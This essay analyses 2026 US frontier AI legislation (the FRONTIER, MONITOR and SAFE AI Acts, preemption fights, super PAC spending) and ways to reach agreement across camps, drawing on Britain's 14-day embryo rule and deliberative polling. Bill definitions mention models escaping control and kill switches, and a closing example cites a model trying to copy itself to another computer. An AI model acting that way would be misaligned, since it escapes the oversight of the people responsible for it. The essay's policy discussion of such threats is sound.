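Groups that worry mainly about catastrophe also opposed the draft. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised its attention to loss of control but told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft would turn a minimum set by the states into a federal maximum, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). His group then ran advertisements against Trahan. A commission of House Democrats said the draft did not meet "the enormity of the moment".

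On 16 June more than 200 state legislators, defending their own powers, asked Congress to remove the preemption. The signers were 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). Democrats had another reason to hold out, according to the same report, because their own plan would probably replace Trahan's compromise if they won the House in November. Industry groups also disliked the draft, as the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported, so rejecting it did not mean turning down a deal that the companies had already accepted.

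In *The Flood*, Leicht criticizes these safety groups, although he shares their concern about frontier AI. He thinks they bet that the terms on offer would keep improving, so they tried to defeat early deals quickly. They also bet on the broad alliance that had beaten the moratorium, and stayed loyal to it. He calls neither bet unreasonable. But the alliance could not easily support any deal that traded state laws on children and jobs for federal rules on frontier safety, so loyalty to it committed the safety groups to opposing such deals too.

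The advertisements against Trahan illustrate Leicht's point. He reports that they ignored the draft's safety rules and linked preemption to civil rights violations, murders and school shootings. One ended with pictures of a candlelight vigil for dead children. A group founded to reduce the dangers of AI was campaigning on its allies' issues against a bill that would have required safety audits. Leicht admits that he liked the draft and that it was almost certainly never going to pass. His larger worry is that other politicians will see how Trahan was treated and decide not to propose compromises.

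### The case for fixing the draft

Bullock reached a different conclusion from both Leicht and the groups. He called the draft the best federal plan for frontier AI yet published, but thought enacting it unchanged would do more harm than good.

He valued the federal rules mainly because the government will need practice regulating AI. If AI becomes a serious threat to national security within ten years, or even two, only the federal government will have the money and authority to deal with it, and it can't build a competent regulator in a few months. CAISI could also have fixed the problem with auditors in Illinois by writing rules on conflicts of interest and revoking the licenses of auditors who did poor work. But the draft didn't make clear what would happen if an auditor found a company's precautions inadequate, and it protected employees who reported illegal conduct but not those who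 reported dangers that were legal.

Bullock objected mainly to the draft's effect on future state laws. States have passed AI laws much more easily than Congress has, and he expected them to pass stronger ones from 2027 to 2029 as the risks became harder to deny. The draft would have blocked many of these, which might have left the country with rules designed for the models of 2026. The three-year limit makes this less worrying than a permanent ban would be.

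He proposed that federal rules on audits, transparency and incident reports replace state rules on only those three subjects. He thought most of the AI safety community would then support the bill or stay neutral.

He also warned critics that refusing a law would not leave AI companies free of federal control. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreigners access to a new model, Fable 5, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. Ten days earlier Trump had signed an order saying that its voluntary program did not authorize mandatory licensing. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration's actions since April nonetheless amount to a licensing regime. Federal control had become stricter without a vote in Congress, but officials could apply it as they liked and companies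 had no settled way to appeal. Developers therefore have a reason to want a law, and the alarmed camp has a reason not to rely on the current arrangement, since officials could relax it just as quickly.

### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier safety part of their draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, with two more sponsors from each party. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, noted that the bill came only seven weeks after the draft.

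The bill's duties depended on a developer's size. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), it covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and sorted their developers into three tiers:

- Every frontier developer would publish a report on a new model's abilities and risks when releasing it, and would report critical safety incidents.
- Large developers, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development, would also publish a safety plan and undergo a yearly audit.
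- Very large developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending, would also hire a licensed verifier to judge continuously whether their precautions were adequate.

The bill defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model would contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident had to involve help with a weapon, serious harmful conduct without human oversight, or a model escaping control. A verifier who found such a risk imminent would have 72 hours to alert the Secretary of Commerce. The secretary could then suspend work on the model or its release for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding, and for 90 days at a time on a full one. A developer that ignored an order could owe $10 million a day for each violation.

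In return, the bill would have let companies demand a quick hearing at which the secretary had to justify the order, and it would have barred all other federal officials from restricting a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would therefore have replaced much of the improvised control that Bullock criticized.

The preemption was also much narrower. States could not add their own duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting, but they could still protect children and regulate how people use AI. This was close to Bullock's one-for-one exchange. It removed the child safety groups' main objection, but the frontier safety groups would still have had to give up stronger state laws on the subject they cared about most.

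The Alliance for a Better Future called the bill "a serious step forward" in comments published by Capitol Releases. The bill went to two House committees, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) still listed it as pending in September. The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) describes a narrower bill that Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced on the same day as Obernolte and Trahan's. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down those systems.

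### Anthropic's draft

By September, pressure for a law was growing. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill within a week. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, called for independent monitors inside AI companies. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), he welcomed the companies' own requests for regulation.

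Companies and safety advocates may mean different things by regulation. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is now. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), evaluators would not have needed a license, and the government would have had to convince a court that a catastrophe was imminent before it could block a model. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

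The episode supports the suspicion that companies might use a mild federal law to prevent a stronger one. It is weaker evidence about Anthropic's motives, because a company could also propose a mild bill because it believes nothing stronger would pass.

### Super PACs and the midterm elections

Both sides also spent heavily on elections through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums but can't donate to candidates. The largest on the industry's side is Leading the Future, backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The other side includes Public First, a network with links to Americans for Responsible Innovation. Anthropic gave $20 million to one of Public First's groups in February 2026.

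The totals quoted for this spending measure different things, and adding them would count some dollars more than once. Leading the Future announced $100 million when it started. Leicht's $200 million is for all the super PACs on the accelerationist side, and probably includes a committee that Meta set up for state elections. Both figures describe money available in the second half of 2025, while Leicht's $19 million is for spending on a single candidate in 2026.

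That candidate was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, who ran in the Democratic primary for the state's 12th congressional district. Public First spent money to elect him, and Leading the Future to defeat him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who had been the favorite from the beginning, so Leading the Future can't take much credit for the result. The national swing between the parties can't explain it either, because this was a primary. The race mainly shows that $19 million was not enough to elect a well-known advocate of AI safety. Leicht thinks the fight may have helped Bores by making him more famous.

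Democrats won both chambers in the general election, and the swing towards them makes any effect of the money hard to see. Senator John Hickenlooper (2026), a Colorado Democrat, wrote on 19 November that they could hold as many as 56 Senate seats after winning in Kansas, Mississippi and Texas, where they hadn't won Senate races in decades. If a super PAC supported ten Democrats in close races that year, most of them might have won even if it persuaded no voters. To measure its effect, researchers would have to compare its candidates with similar ones who got no help.

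Super PACs can also influence politicians they never run advertisements against. In his earlier essay, Leicht imagined Leading the Future calling congressional offices, mentioning its $100 million and naming the safety groups it hoped they would avoid. In *The Flood*, he wrote that party leaders were encouraging members not to take a position on AI at all. This influence cannot be fully measured, because nobody can count the bills that politicians decided not to write. But any fear of super PACs had limits, since members of Congress proposed stronger rules within weeks of the election.

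### Did AI decide votes?

In NBC's exit poll, more than half of midterm voters called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in how they voted, according to Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*. In June, only 6% of voters had named AI as one of their two most important issues. AI probably became more important to voters over the summer, but the questions are too different to measure by how much, since a voter can call several issues major factors but pick only two as the most important.

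The exit poll also combined AI with data centers, so that majority would include people worried about water as well as people worried about superintelligence. Local ballot measures on data centers are similarly limited as evidence, because someone may vote against a site over electricity prices or noise and have no opinion on frontier models.

The answer also doesn't show which party gained. Most voters in both parties want stricter AI rules, so a voter who treated AI as a major factor could have chosen either party's candidate. AI may have decided some votes without contributing much to the Democratic victory. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and this one followed two years of unified Republican government.

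Democratic leaders nevertheless treated AI as part of their mandate. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland challenged Chuck Schumer for Senate majority leader and published an AI plan on 23 November. Giella (2026), in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*, reports that Van Hollen promised mandatory independent evaluations, liability for developers and a joint committee of both chambers. Hickok and Rotenberg, who run an AI policy center, were more concerned about openness and called it a serious mistake that Schumer had held much of the Senate's 2023 work on AI in private.

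Hickenlooper asked both men for a plan for the first day of the new Congress and suggested a ban on AI systems that improve themselves without human control. He also wanted to use AI to position Democrats "as the party Americans trust". But if AI safety becomes a Democratic cause, as climate change did, a bill could lose the Republican votes it would need even with 56 Democrats in favor.

### Three bills in December

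On 19 November, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, and a discussion draft followed in early December. Targeted News Service reported that Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act. The table compares these bills with the two earlier versions.

| Proposal | Who checks the models | Power to stop a model | Stronger state safety laws | Republican sponsors |
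|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft (June) | Licensed private auditors | Unclear when precautions are inadequate | Overridden for three years | 1 |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | Licensed private verifiers | Temporary emergency orders | Overridden on three subjects | 3 |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verifiers | Government can block dangerous models | Remain in force | None |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verifiers | Developers need approval before release | Remain in force | None |
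| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Commerce Secretary can block release | Remain in force | 1 |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. It would also let CAISI limit how quickly a developer's models gain new abilities and require human oversight of AI research, so CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI development. The MONITOR Act would turn the administration's improvised approval of new models into a formal licensing system. The revised FRONTIER Act is the mildest and would set no binding federal safety standards.

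The treatment of state laws had changed completely since June. In the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs called her proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", which answers Carson's objection to the June draft almost word for word. Maloy liked that it let Utah, her home state, set its own safeguards. Dropping preemption can therefore attract Republicans who care about states' rights, but it drives away those who want a single national standard. Obernolte is still talking to Trahan but has not put his name to her revised bill.

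Most of the SAFE AI Act's requirements would take effect 18 months after it became law, which would give opponents time to ask for changes. The Commerce Secretary, however, could issue emergency orders almost immediately. If Trump signed the act on 1 July 2027, most of the requirements would start in January 2029, when a new Congress and a new president take office.

In the European Union, passing an AI law did not end the dispute over regulation. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024 and planned to apply most of the duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, from August 2026. Companies and some governments kept arguing that the rules were too burdensome and that the technical standards weren't ready. In July 2026, days before the deadline, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus took effect and postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The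 National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The amendment also made the law stricter in one respect by banning apps that make fake nude images of people. Having a law in place gave supporters of regulation an advantage, since opponents had to win a vote to change it.

### Was the refusal worth it?

The safety groups that rejected the June draft can point out that every serious proposal since then except Anthropic's has offered them better terms. Preemption shrank to three subjects within seven weeks and had disappeared from the main bills by December. In the meantime, the government gained the power, at least on paper, to stop a dangerous model.

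The safety groups' refusal to endorse the draft was only one reason for the later changes. State legislators, unions and child safety groups also fought the preemption. Several AI executives asked for a slowdown in September, new AI incidents alarmed Congress, and Democrats won the election. Some of the stronger bills would probably have appeared even if the safety groups had endorsed the draft. But after endorsing it, they could have found it harder to demand more in July, and Obernolte and Trahan might have seen less need to narrow the preemption.

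The groups probably gave up little by refusing, because the draft was so unlikely to get past the House Speaker and the president. Suppose their support would have given the draft a 5% chance of becoming law, and a stricter law would be worth twice as much to them. Refusing then made sense if it raised the chance of the stricter law by more than 2.5 percentage points. A group that had more faith in the draft, or was more worried about the next two years, would need a larger increase to justify refusing.

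Leicht's fear that the attacks on Trahan would scare off other dealmakers has so far proved exaggerated. Trahan introduced a new bill with five co-sponsors, and Maloy joined Democrats on a stricter one. Other Republicans may have seen the advertisements and stayed away, but there would be no record of it.

A more visible drawback is the loss of Republican sponsors. The July bill, which kept some preemption, had three. Trahan's revised version, which dropped preemption, has none, and the SAFE AI Act has one. Companies also have less reason to stay neutral on a bill that gives them no relief from state laws, much as the stronger tobacco bill of 1998 lost the industry's support. If Democrats do hold 56 Senate seats and all vote for the same bill, they will still need four Republicans to end debate. To override a veto, they would need 11 Republicans and two-thirds of the House.

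None of the three bills is law, and this Congress ends in January. The groups that refused the June draft have so far gained better proposals, but the rules in force still come from the states and from the Commerce Department's decisions about each new model.

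## Finding rules that opposed groups can accept

To pass, any of the December bills would need votes from senators who disagree about how dangerous AI is. They could agree on a rule even if they never settle that question.

### Agreeing on a rule without agreeing on the reason

People can support the same law to protect endangered species for different reasons. Some feel a duty to nature, others value stable ecosystems, and others hope that an obscure plant will yield a medicine. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1994) calls this an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people agree on a result, and perhaps on a modest explanation for it, but leave the deeper questions open. He was thinking mainly of judges, who must decide many cases quickly alongside colleagues with different philosophies, but he thought the idea might apply to democratic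 politics too.

Sunstein advises arguing at the lowest level of abstraction that will settle the matter. He quotes Stephen Breyer, who helped write the federal sentencing guidelines and later joined the Supreme Court. Breyer was explaining why the sentencing commission had relied on past practice instead of working out from first principles how much punishment each crime deserves. "We couldn't," he said, because there were good arguments on opposite sides.

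People can also agree on a general principle while disagreeing about what it requires. Sunstein counts this as another kind of incompletely theorized agreement. Legislators often create an agency this way, calling for "feasible" or "reasonable" rules and leaving others to decide what those words mean. For frontier AI, people might agree on the principle that developers should act responsibly but disagree about a particular rule, such as requiring developers to report serious incidents within 15 days.

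The philosopher John Rawls described a related idea, the overlapping consensus, in which people with different religions and moral outlooks support the same basic principles of justice for their own reasons. Legal Theory Lexicon (2004) gives the example of Catholics who rely on natural law and secular humanists who reach similar principles by another route. Sunstein explains that Rawls was mainly interested in people who agree on abstract principles but disagree about particulars, whereas Sunstein was interested in people who agree on particulars but disagree about principles. An overlapping consensus also has to support a whole constitution for generations, while an incompletely theorized agreement might cover only a speed limit.

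Rawls (1987), in *On the Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, warned that an arrangement that rests only on self-interest or group interest would be unstable. If AI companies accept a law only because they fear a stricter one, they will have a reason to attack it as soon as the threat fades. They would be more likely to leave the law alone if they also found it useful, for example because it exposed careless rivals.

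### Present harms and future harms

People who fear an AI catastrophe often quarrel with people who worry about present harms, though both want AI regulated. Arnold and Toner (2024) explain why in *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*. People who worry about present harms point to AI surveillance and miserable working conditions for data laborers, and many of them dismiss talk of extinction as hype, or as a trick by companies to distract from their products. Many who fear a catastrophe think present harms are trivial by comparison.

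Some AI policy researchers have proposed an incompletely theorized agreement between these groups. The researchers think this approach makes sense when a practical problem is urgent and people can't resolve the underlying disagreement soon. Rules against AI disinformation, for instance, could appeal both to someone worried about the next election and to someone who thinks a badly informed public would handle a catastrophe poorly. Activists from both groups have already worked together on military uses of AI.

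The same researchers warn that an agreement that ignores people's reasons can suddenly break down when AI changes and those reasons no longer support the same policy. An early deal may also end a conversation that would have led both groups to a better one. The worst result, in their view, would be an agreement on vague principles, which discourages open argument without producing a usable rule. They therefore recommend agreeing on concrete measures, such as a certification scheme with specified safety tests.

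People who worry about present harms may still refuse to cooperate if they think talk of extinction distracts the public from their concerns. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks this objection into steps and finds weak points in each. One step is that fear of extinction increases hype and investment in AI. But the success of ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the fear, and more investment wouldn't necessarily stop anyone from dealing with current harms.

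Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested how narratives about AI affect readers. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines and opening passages about AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. All participants then rated various effects AI might have.

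The catastrophe headlines raised ratings of AI's ability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 points in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the first experiment, ratings of AI's ability to cause present harms also rose, by 0.18 points. The best evidence that the headlines distracted people from present harms comes from the second experiment, in which people rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result was borderline significant after correcting for the number of tests, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. People still rated present harms as more likely than existential ones after reading about extinction.

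A few headlines can't reproduce the effect of years of news coverage. A reader can also worry about two dangers at once more easily than a Senate committee with limited time can hold hearings on both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that the experiments are evidence against the idea that individuals get distracted, but leave open what happens to funding and regulators' attention.

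Talk of extinction may also be a poor way to win support. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that it hasn't produced a lasting public movement, and that concern rises when messages mention more immediate harms such as lost jobs and damage to mental health.

Experts' worries are also spread across many risks rather than split into two groups. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 272 experts, who chose the three types of AI risk that concerned them most for 2025–2030. Only 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most common answer. The next most common were the centralization of power, at 23.5%, and disinformation, at 22.1%. A bill about only one of these dangers would leave out the main worries of many experts, while a duty to report incidents could cover several.

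### Britain's 14-day rule

In 1978 a British woman gave birth to Louise Brown, the first baby conceived through in vitro fertilization (IVF). The technique left spare embryos, which scientists wanted to study. People who believed that human life deserved full protection from the moment of fertilization wanted to forbid the research. Others saw an early embryo as a cluster of cells and thought it could help infertile couples to study them. In July 1982 the government set up an inquiry under the philosopher Mary Warnock. Two years later, her committee recommended allowing research on embryos for up to 14 days after fertilization and making it a crime to keep one alive in a laboratory for longer.

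*A 14-day limit for bioethics* (Cavaliere, 2017) describes how the committee reached this number. The committee took evidence from about 300 experts and organizations and received 695 letters and submissions from the public. Its members looked for a point at which research should stop, instead of trying to settle when an embryo becomes a person. They considered the fifth day, when an embryo begins implanting in the womb, and the eleventh, when it finishes. The biologist Anne McLaren, a member of the committee, suggested the fourteenth. The primitive streak, from which the spinal cord develops, appears at about that time, and the embryo can no longer split into twins.

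People could accept this limit for different reasons. One person might think an embryo that could still become twins isn't yet an individual, while another might care only about whether it can feel anything. In BBVA OpenMind's *Ethics and Embryology*, Warnock stressed that an embryo with no trace of a nervous system can't have experiences. She also wanted a rule that was easy to enforce. "Everyone can count up to 14," she said, according to BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026).

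But three members of the committee refused to endorse any research on embryos. Critics on both sides called the limit arbitrary and complained that the committee had avoided the main question. For someone who believes an embryo is a person from fertilization, a 14-day limit still allows people to be killed during those 14 days.

### Six years to a law

Parliament's first debates on the report were hostile. In December 1984 Enoch Powell, a member of Parliament (MP), introduced a bill to ban creating or using human embryos except to help an infertile woman become pregnant. In February 1985 MPs backed it by 238 votes to 66 at its second reading, the first main vote on a bill. The Spectator (1985) wrote that the vote had probably ended any chance of a law based on Warnock's compromise.

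Powell's bill never completed its remaining stages. Ken Hargreaves, an MP who tried to revive it, complained in Parliament that a minority was using delaying tactics against a bill with a huge majority (Hansard). Embryo research remained legal in the meantime, with no statutory limits, so the deadlock favored researchers, as deadlock over cloning did in America. Parliament acted much faster on commercial surrogacy, which Warnock's inquiry had also covered, and in 1985 it passed a law to stop commercial agencies. A minister later recalled that everyone had agreed to stop them (Hansard, 1990).

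Scientists used the delay to campaign. They wrote to MPs, briefed journalists and formed a group called Progress, according to *The politics of human embryo research and the motivation to achieve PGD* (Theodosiou and Johnson, 2011). Johnson was one of the campaigners, so this isn't a neutral account. The campaigners emphasized that research could help doctors test IVF embryos for genetic disease before placing them in the womb. In an April 1985 poll, support for embryo research rose from 32% to 51% when the question mentioned eliminating genetic diseases.

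Powell approved of such tests, and this divided his own side. Some of his allies refused to support a bill that would let doctors discard embryos with genetic defects. Five days before the decisive vote, doctors in London announced the first pregnancy after such a test. On 23 April 1990 MPs voted 366 to 195 against a ban on embryo research, according to the Christian Institute's *Embryo Experiments 1990 vote*. The party leaders let them vote according to their conscience.

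The compromise probably succeeded by winning over people in the middle. The number of MPs voting for research rose from 66 to 366, while the number voting against it fell only from 238 to 195, so these votes don't show that many opponents changed their minds. More than half of all MPs had not voted in 1985, and a general election took place between the two votes. The compromise lasted, and more than a dozen other countries adopted a 14-day limit. In 2005 a committee of MPs still considered Warnock's approach the most ethically sound and pragmatic solution, according to Times Higher Education's *UK Parliament Science and Technology Committee Report on Human Reproductive Technologies* (2005).

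### When the limit began to matter

For a long time the 14-day limit restricted hardly anyone, because scientists couldn't keep embryos alive in the laboratory for more than about a week. In 2016 two teams kept them alive for 12 or 13 days, and researchers soon called for a longer limit. Cavaliere argued that the rule shouldn't change just because longer experiments had become possible and useful. She valued the rule as a way of respecting people on both sides.

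Britain's embryo regulator disagreed and in November 2024 recommended letting researchers apply, case by case, to study embryos for up to 28 days, according to Progress Educational Trust's *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*. In December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2026), an independent body, recommended an upper limit of 30 days, though only Parliament can change the law.

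In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*, the ethicist Anna Smajdor questions whether the limit on embryo research was ever a moral constraint, since scientists asked for an extension once it began to affect them. An AI company might likewise accept a ban on releasing models with a dangerous ability that no model has yet, then start lobbying against it when its own model gets close. Embryo research reached that point 26 years after the law passed, but AI could reach it within months.

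The 1990 law also created a regulator and required a license for every embryo research project, so scientists faced oversight long before the 14-day limit mattered.

### A test for broad agreement

A poll's overall result can hide a group that strongly rejects a rule. Suppose 30% of the public is alarmed about AI, 25% is dismissive and the other 45% has mixed views. The table gives invented levels of support for three measures.

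| Measure | Alarmed (30%) | Mixed (45%) | Dismissive (25%) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | 95% | 85% | 60% | 82% |
| Licensing | 95% | 65% | 20% | 63% |
| More money for government testing | 60% | 65% | 55% | 61% |

The overall figure weights each group by its size. For incident reporting, it is 0.30 × 95 + 0.45 × 85 + 0.25 × 60, or about 82%. Licensing is slightly more popular overall than government testing, but four-fifths of the dismissive group reject it. Government testing and incident reporting each have majority support in every group.

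Broad support matters most when the people in power are divided differently from the public. If 100 senators split as the public does, licensing gets 63 votes and can pass. But if 35 senators are dismissive, 35 mixed and 30 alarmed, licensing gets 58 votes and fails, while incident reporting still gets 79. A measure with support in every group is also less likely to be repealed after an election.

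The test works only if pollsters sort people by how dangerous they think AI is before asking about rules. If they count everyone who opposes regulation as dismissive, that group will reject almost every rule by definition. The groups must also be fairly large, or a handful of people could veto anything. And even if 60% of the dismissive group supports a rule, the other 40% could be determined enough to call their senators to oppose it.

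### Which AI measures come closest

Polls usually compare parties, which is only a rough substitute for this test. *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* (Cawley, 2026) reports that 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans in AIPI's June poll favored a guaranteed off switch for AI. In both parties, 72% supported mandatory safety tests before release.

Equal support in both parties doesn't guarantee support among dismissive people. If they make up a quarter of each party, support for the tests could reach 72% with all of them opposed, as long as 96% of everyone else was in favor. Under the same assumption, the off switch must have some support among dismissive people. Even if everyone else supported it, nearly a third of dismissive Republicans and just over half of dismissive Democrats would have to support it to produce its overall support in each party.

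In the same poll, 84% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans agreed that companies shouldn't build AI until it is controllable. This rule sounds stricter than a safety test, yet it was more popular, perhaps because people could decide for themselves what "controllable" means. Someone in the dismissive camp may think current models are already controllable. The agreement might disappear if Congress had to define the word.

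Arnold and Toner list measures that could satisfy both people who fear catastrophe and people who worry about present harms. The table covers four of them and adds reasons someone in the dismissive camp might also agree.

| Measure | Fear of catastrophe | Worry about present harms | Dismissive camp | Likely dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Early warning of dangerous behavior | A record of who suffers | Evidence before any stricter rule | What counts as an incident |
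| Government expertise and better tests | Shows when a model becomes dangerous | Measures bias and errors | May show that fears are exaggerated | What happens after a bad result |
| Outside audits | Check companies' safety claims | Check how products treat people | Rely on private firms | Who chooses and pays the auditor |
| Clear liability | Makes recklessness expensive | Compensates victims | Leaves decisions to courts | Whether victims must prove carelessness |

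Incident reporting probably comes closest to being a rule that opposed groups can accept. Opponents of regulation often say that the government should wait for evidence of real harm, which makes sense only if someone collects that evidence. Aviation and cybersecurity already have reporting systems, and California's S.B. 53 includes a reporting requirement. Companies may still resist. Arnold and Toner expect serious opposition because similar disclosure rules in cybersecurity faced strong resistance.

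Better government testing is also a strong candidate, since people who disagree about the danger can each expect the results to prove them right. Agreement becomes harder once a bad result can stop a release. An off-switch requirement is harder to agree on than testing but easier than blocking releases, because a law could require companies to keep the ability to shut down a model without giving the government power to order it. A Democrat and a Republican sponsored the House bill on off switches.

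### Deliberation

Most people who answer polls about AI have spent little time on the details. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of people answer a survey, read balanced briefings, discuss the issue in small groups, question experts and then answer the survey again. One such poll, America in One Room, brought more than 500 registered voters to Texas for a long weekend in September 2019 to discuss immigration, health care and three other issues. A control group answered the same questions without attending.

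The political scientist James Fishkin and colleagues reported in 2021 that Republicans and Democrats moved closer on most of the proposals that had divided them most sharply. The share of Republicans who wanted undocumented immigrants to leave the country before applying for legal status fell from 79% to 40%. Democrats became much less supportive of some expensive new programs. Participants also felt warmer toward the other party.

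About a year later, the participants still differed from the control group in how they voted and how engaged they were with politics, but this doesn't show that their agreement on policy lasted equally well. They had also spent several days with balanced information and trained moderators, while voters in a real campaign would see advertisements from super PACs.

Deliberation on AI has mostly avoided the hardest questions about frontier models. In 2023 Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held online discussions with 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. The participants discussed how chatbots should behave, which is easier to agree on than whether a government should be able to stop a model's release.

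Organizers can also influence the result through their choice of experts. The Nuffield Council held a citizens' summit on embryo research for about 110 people. Smajdor objected that scientists, who would gain most from a longer limit, were the ones who taught participants about its benefits. A citizens' assembly on AI would have the same problem, because many of the people who understand frontier models best work for the companies that build them.

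AI itself may help people find common ground. In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind published a study of an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine. Members of a small group write their opinions, and the system drafts a statement that it predicts they will support. They criticize the draft, and the system revises it. Over several experiments with 5,734 people in Britain, participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points.

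That is a modest gain in approval of a written statement, which people might support partly because it leaves out the detail that divides them. An AI company's system would also be an awkward mediator in a dispute over how to regulate AI companies.

### False beliefs about what others think

People may keep quiet about a view because they wrongly believe that few others share it. In *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support*, Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022) asked 6,119 adults to estimate what share of Americans supported four climate policies. The average estimates ranged from 37% to 43%, but polls with the same wording put actual support between 66% and 80%. For a carbon tax, the estimate was 37% and actual support was 67%. Even Democrats thought these policies had only minority support.

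Sparkman and colleagues measured this mistake but did not test the effect of correcting it. The economist Peter Andre and colleagues tested this in a 2024 study of 8,000 Americans by telling some participants how many others were trying to fight global warming or thought people should. This raised support for climate policies and willingness to donate to a climate charity, most of all among skeptics.

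Some evidence also suggests that the effect of a correction can last. In 2022 the sociologist Joseph Mernyk and colleagues found that Democrats and Republicans greatly overestimated each other's support for political violence. A short correction reduced people's own support for violence by 34% in one experiment, and in another the effect was still detectable about a month later. Corrections may not have the same effect on opinions about AI policy, because learning that a safety rule is popular does not remove a fear in the way that learning that opponents are peaceful does.

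Correcting people's beliefs about what others think can help only where a majority already exists. An advertisement could truthfully tell Americans that most people in both parties want safety standards, but accurate figures would show that the public is divided on whether to risk falling behind other countries.

### Reaching legislators

Agreement within a small group does not always change the law. In 2004 the Canadian province of British Columbia asked a citizens' assembly to recommend a voting system, and its members backed a new one by 146 votes to 7. In a referendum the next year, 57.7% of voters agreed, short of the 60% the government required. But in Ireland, a citizens' assembly recommended a more liberal abortion law, the government held a referendum in 2018, and 66% of voters approved the change. Both governments had promised to respond to their assemblies. An assembly on AI that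 nobody in Congress had asked for would start with less influence.

Politicians don't always know what their voters want. Sparkman and colleagues cite research in which many congressional staff underestimated local support for limits on carbon pollution. In 2008 the political scientists Daniel Butler and David Nickerson polled voters on a spending proposal and sent a random half of New Mexico's state representatives the results for their own districts. Those who received the results were much more likely to vote with their constituents.

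But when Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter later offered 2,346 legislators a website that showed opinion in their districts, only 11% looked at it, and those who did were no better at judging what their constituents thought. A poll on a bill about to come to a vote may be harder to ignore than a general website.

### Are agreed rules too vague or too weak?

A rule that nearly everyone accepts may be too vague to change what companies do. People who agreed to "reasonable precautions" may disagree once a regulator has to decide whether six weeks of testing is reasonable. Vague wording can still become strict if someone has the power to interpret it. The Clean Air Act of 1970 called for air quality standards with "an adequate margin of safety". The Environmental Protection Agency turned these words into numerical limits, and in 2001 the Supreme Court ruled that the agency could not consider costs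 when setting them. The same words would have much less effect in a voluntary AI accord.

A precise rule can also be weak. A company could report every serious incident on time and still release a dangerous model. People who expect the first serious incident to be irreversible would find a report afterward useless. Reports of near misses, such as a model trying and failing to copy itself to another computer, would help more, so the definition of an incident matters as much as the duty to report one.

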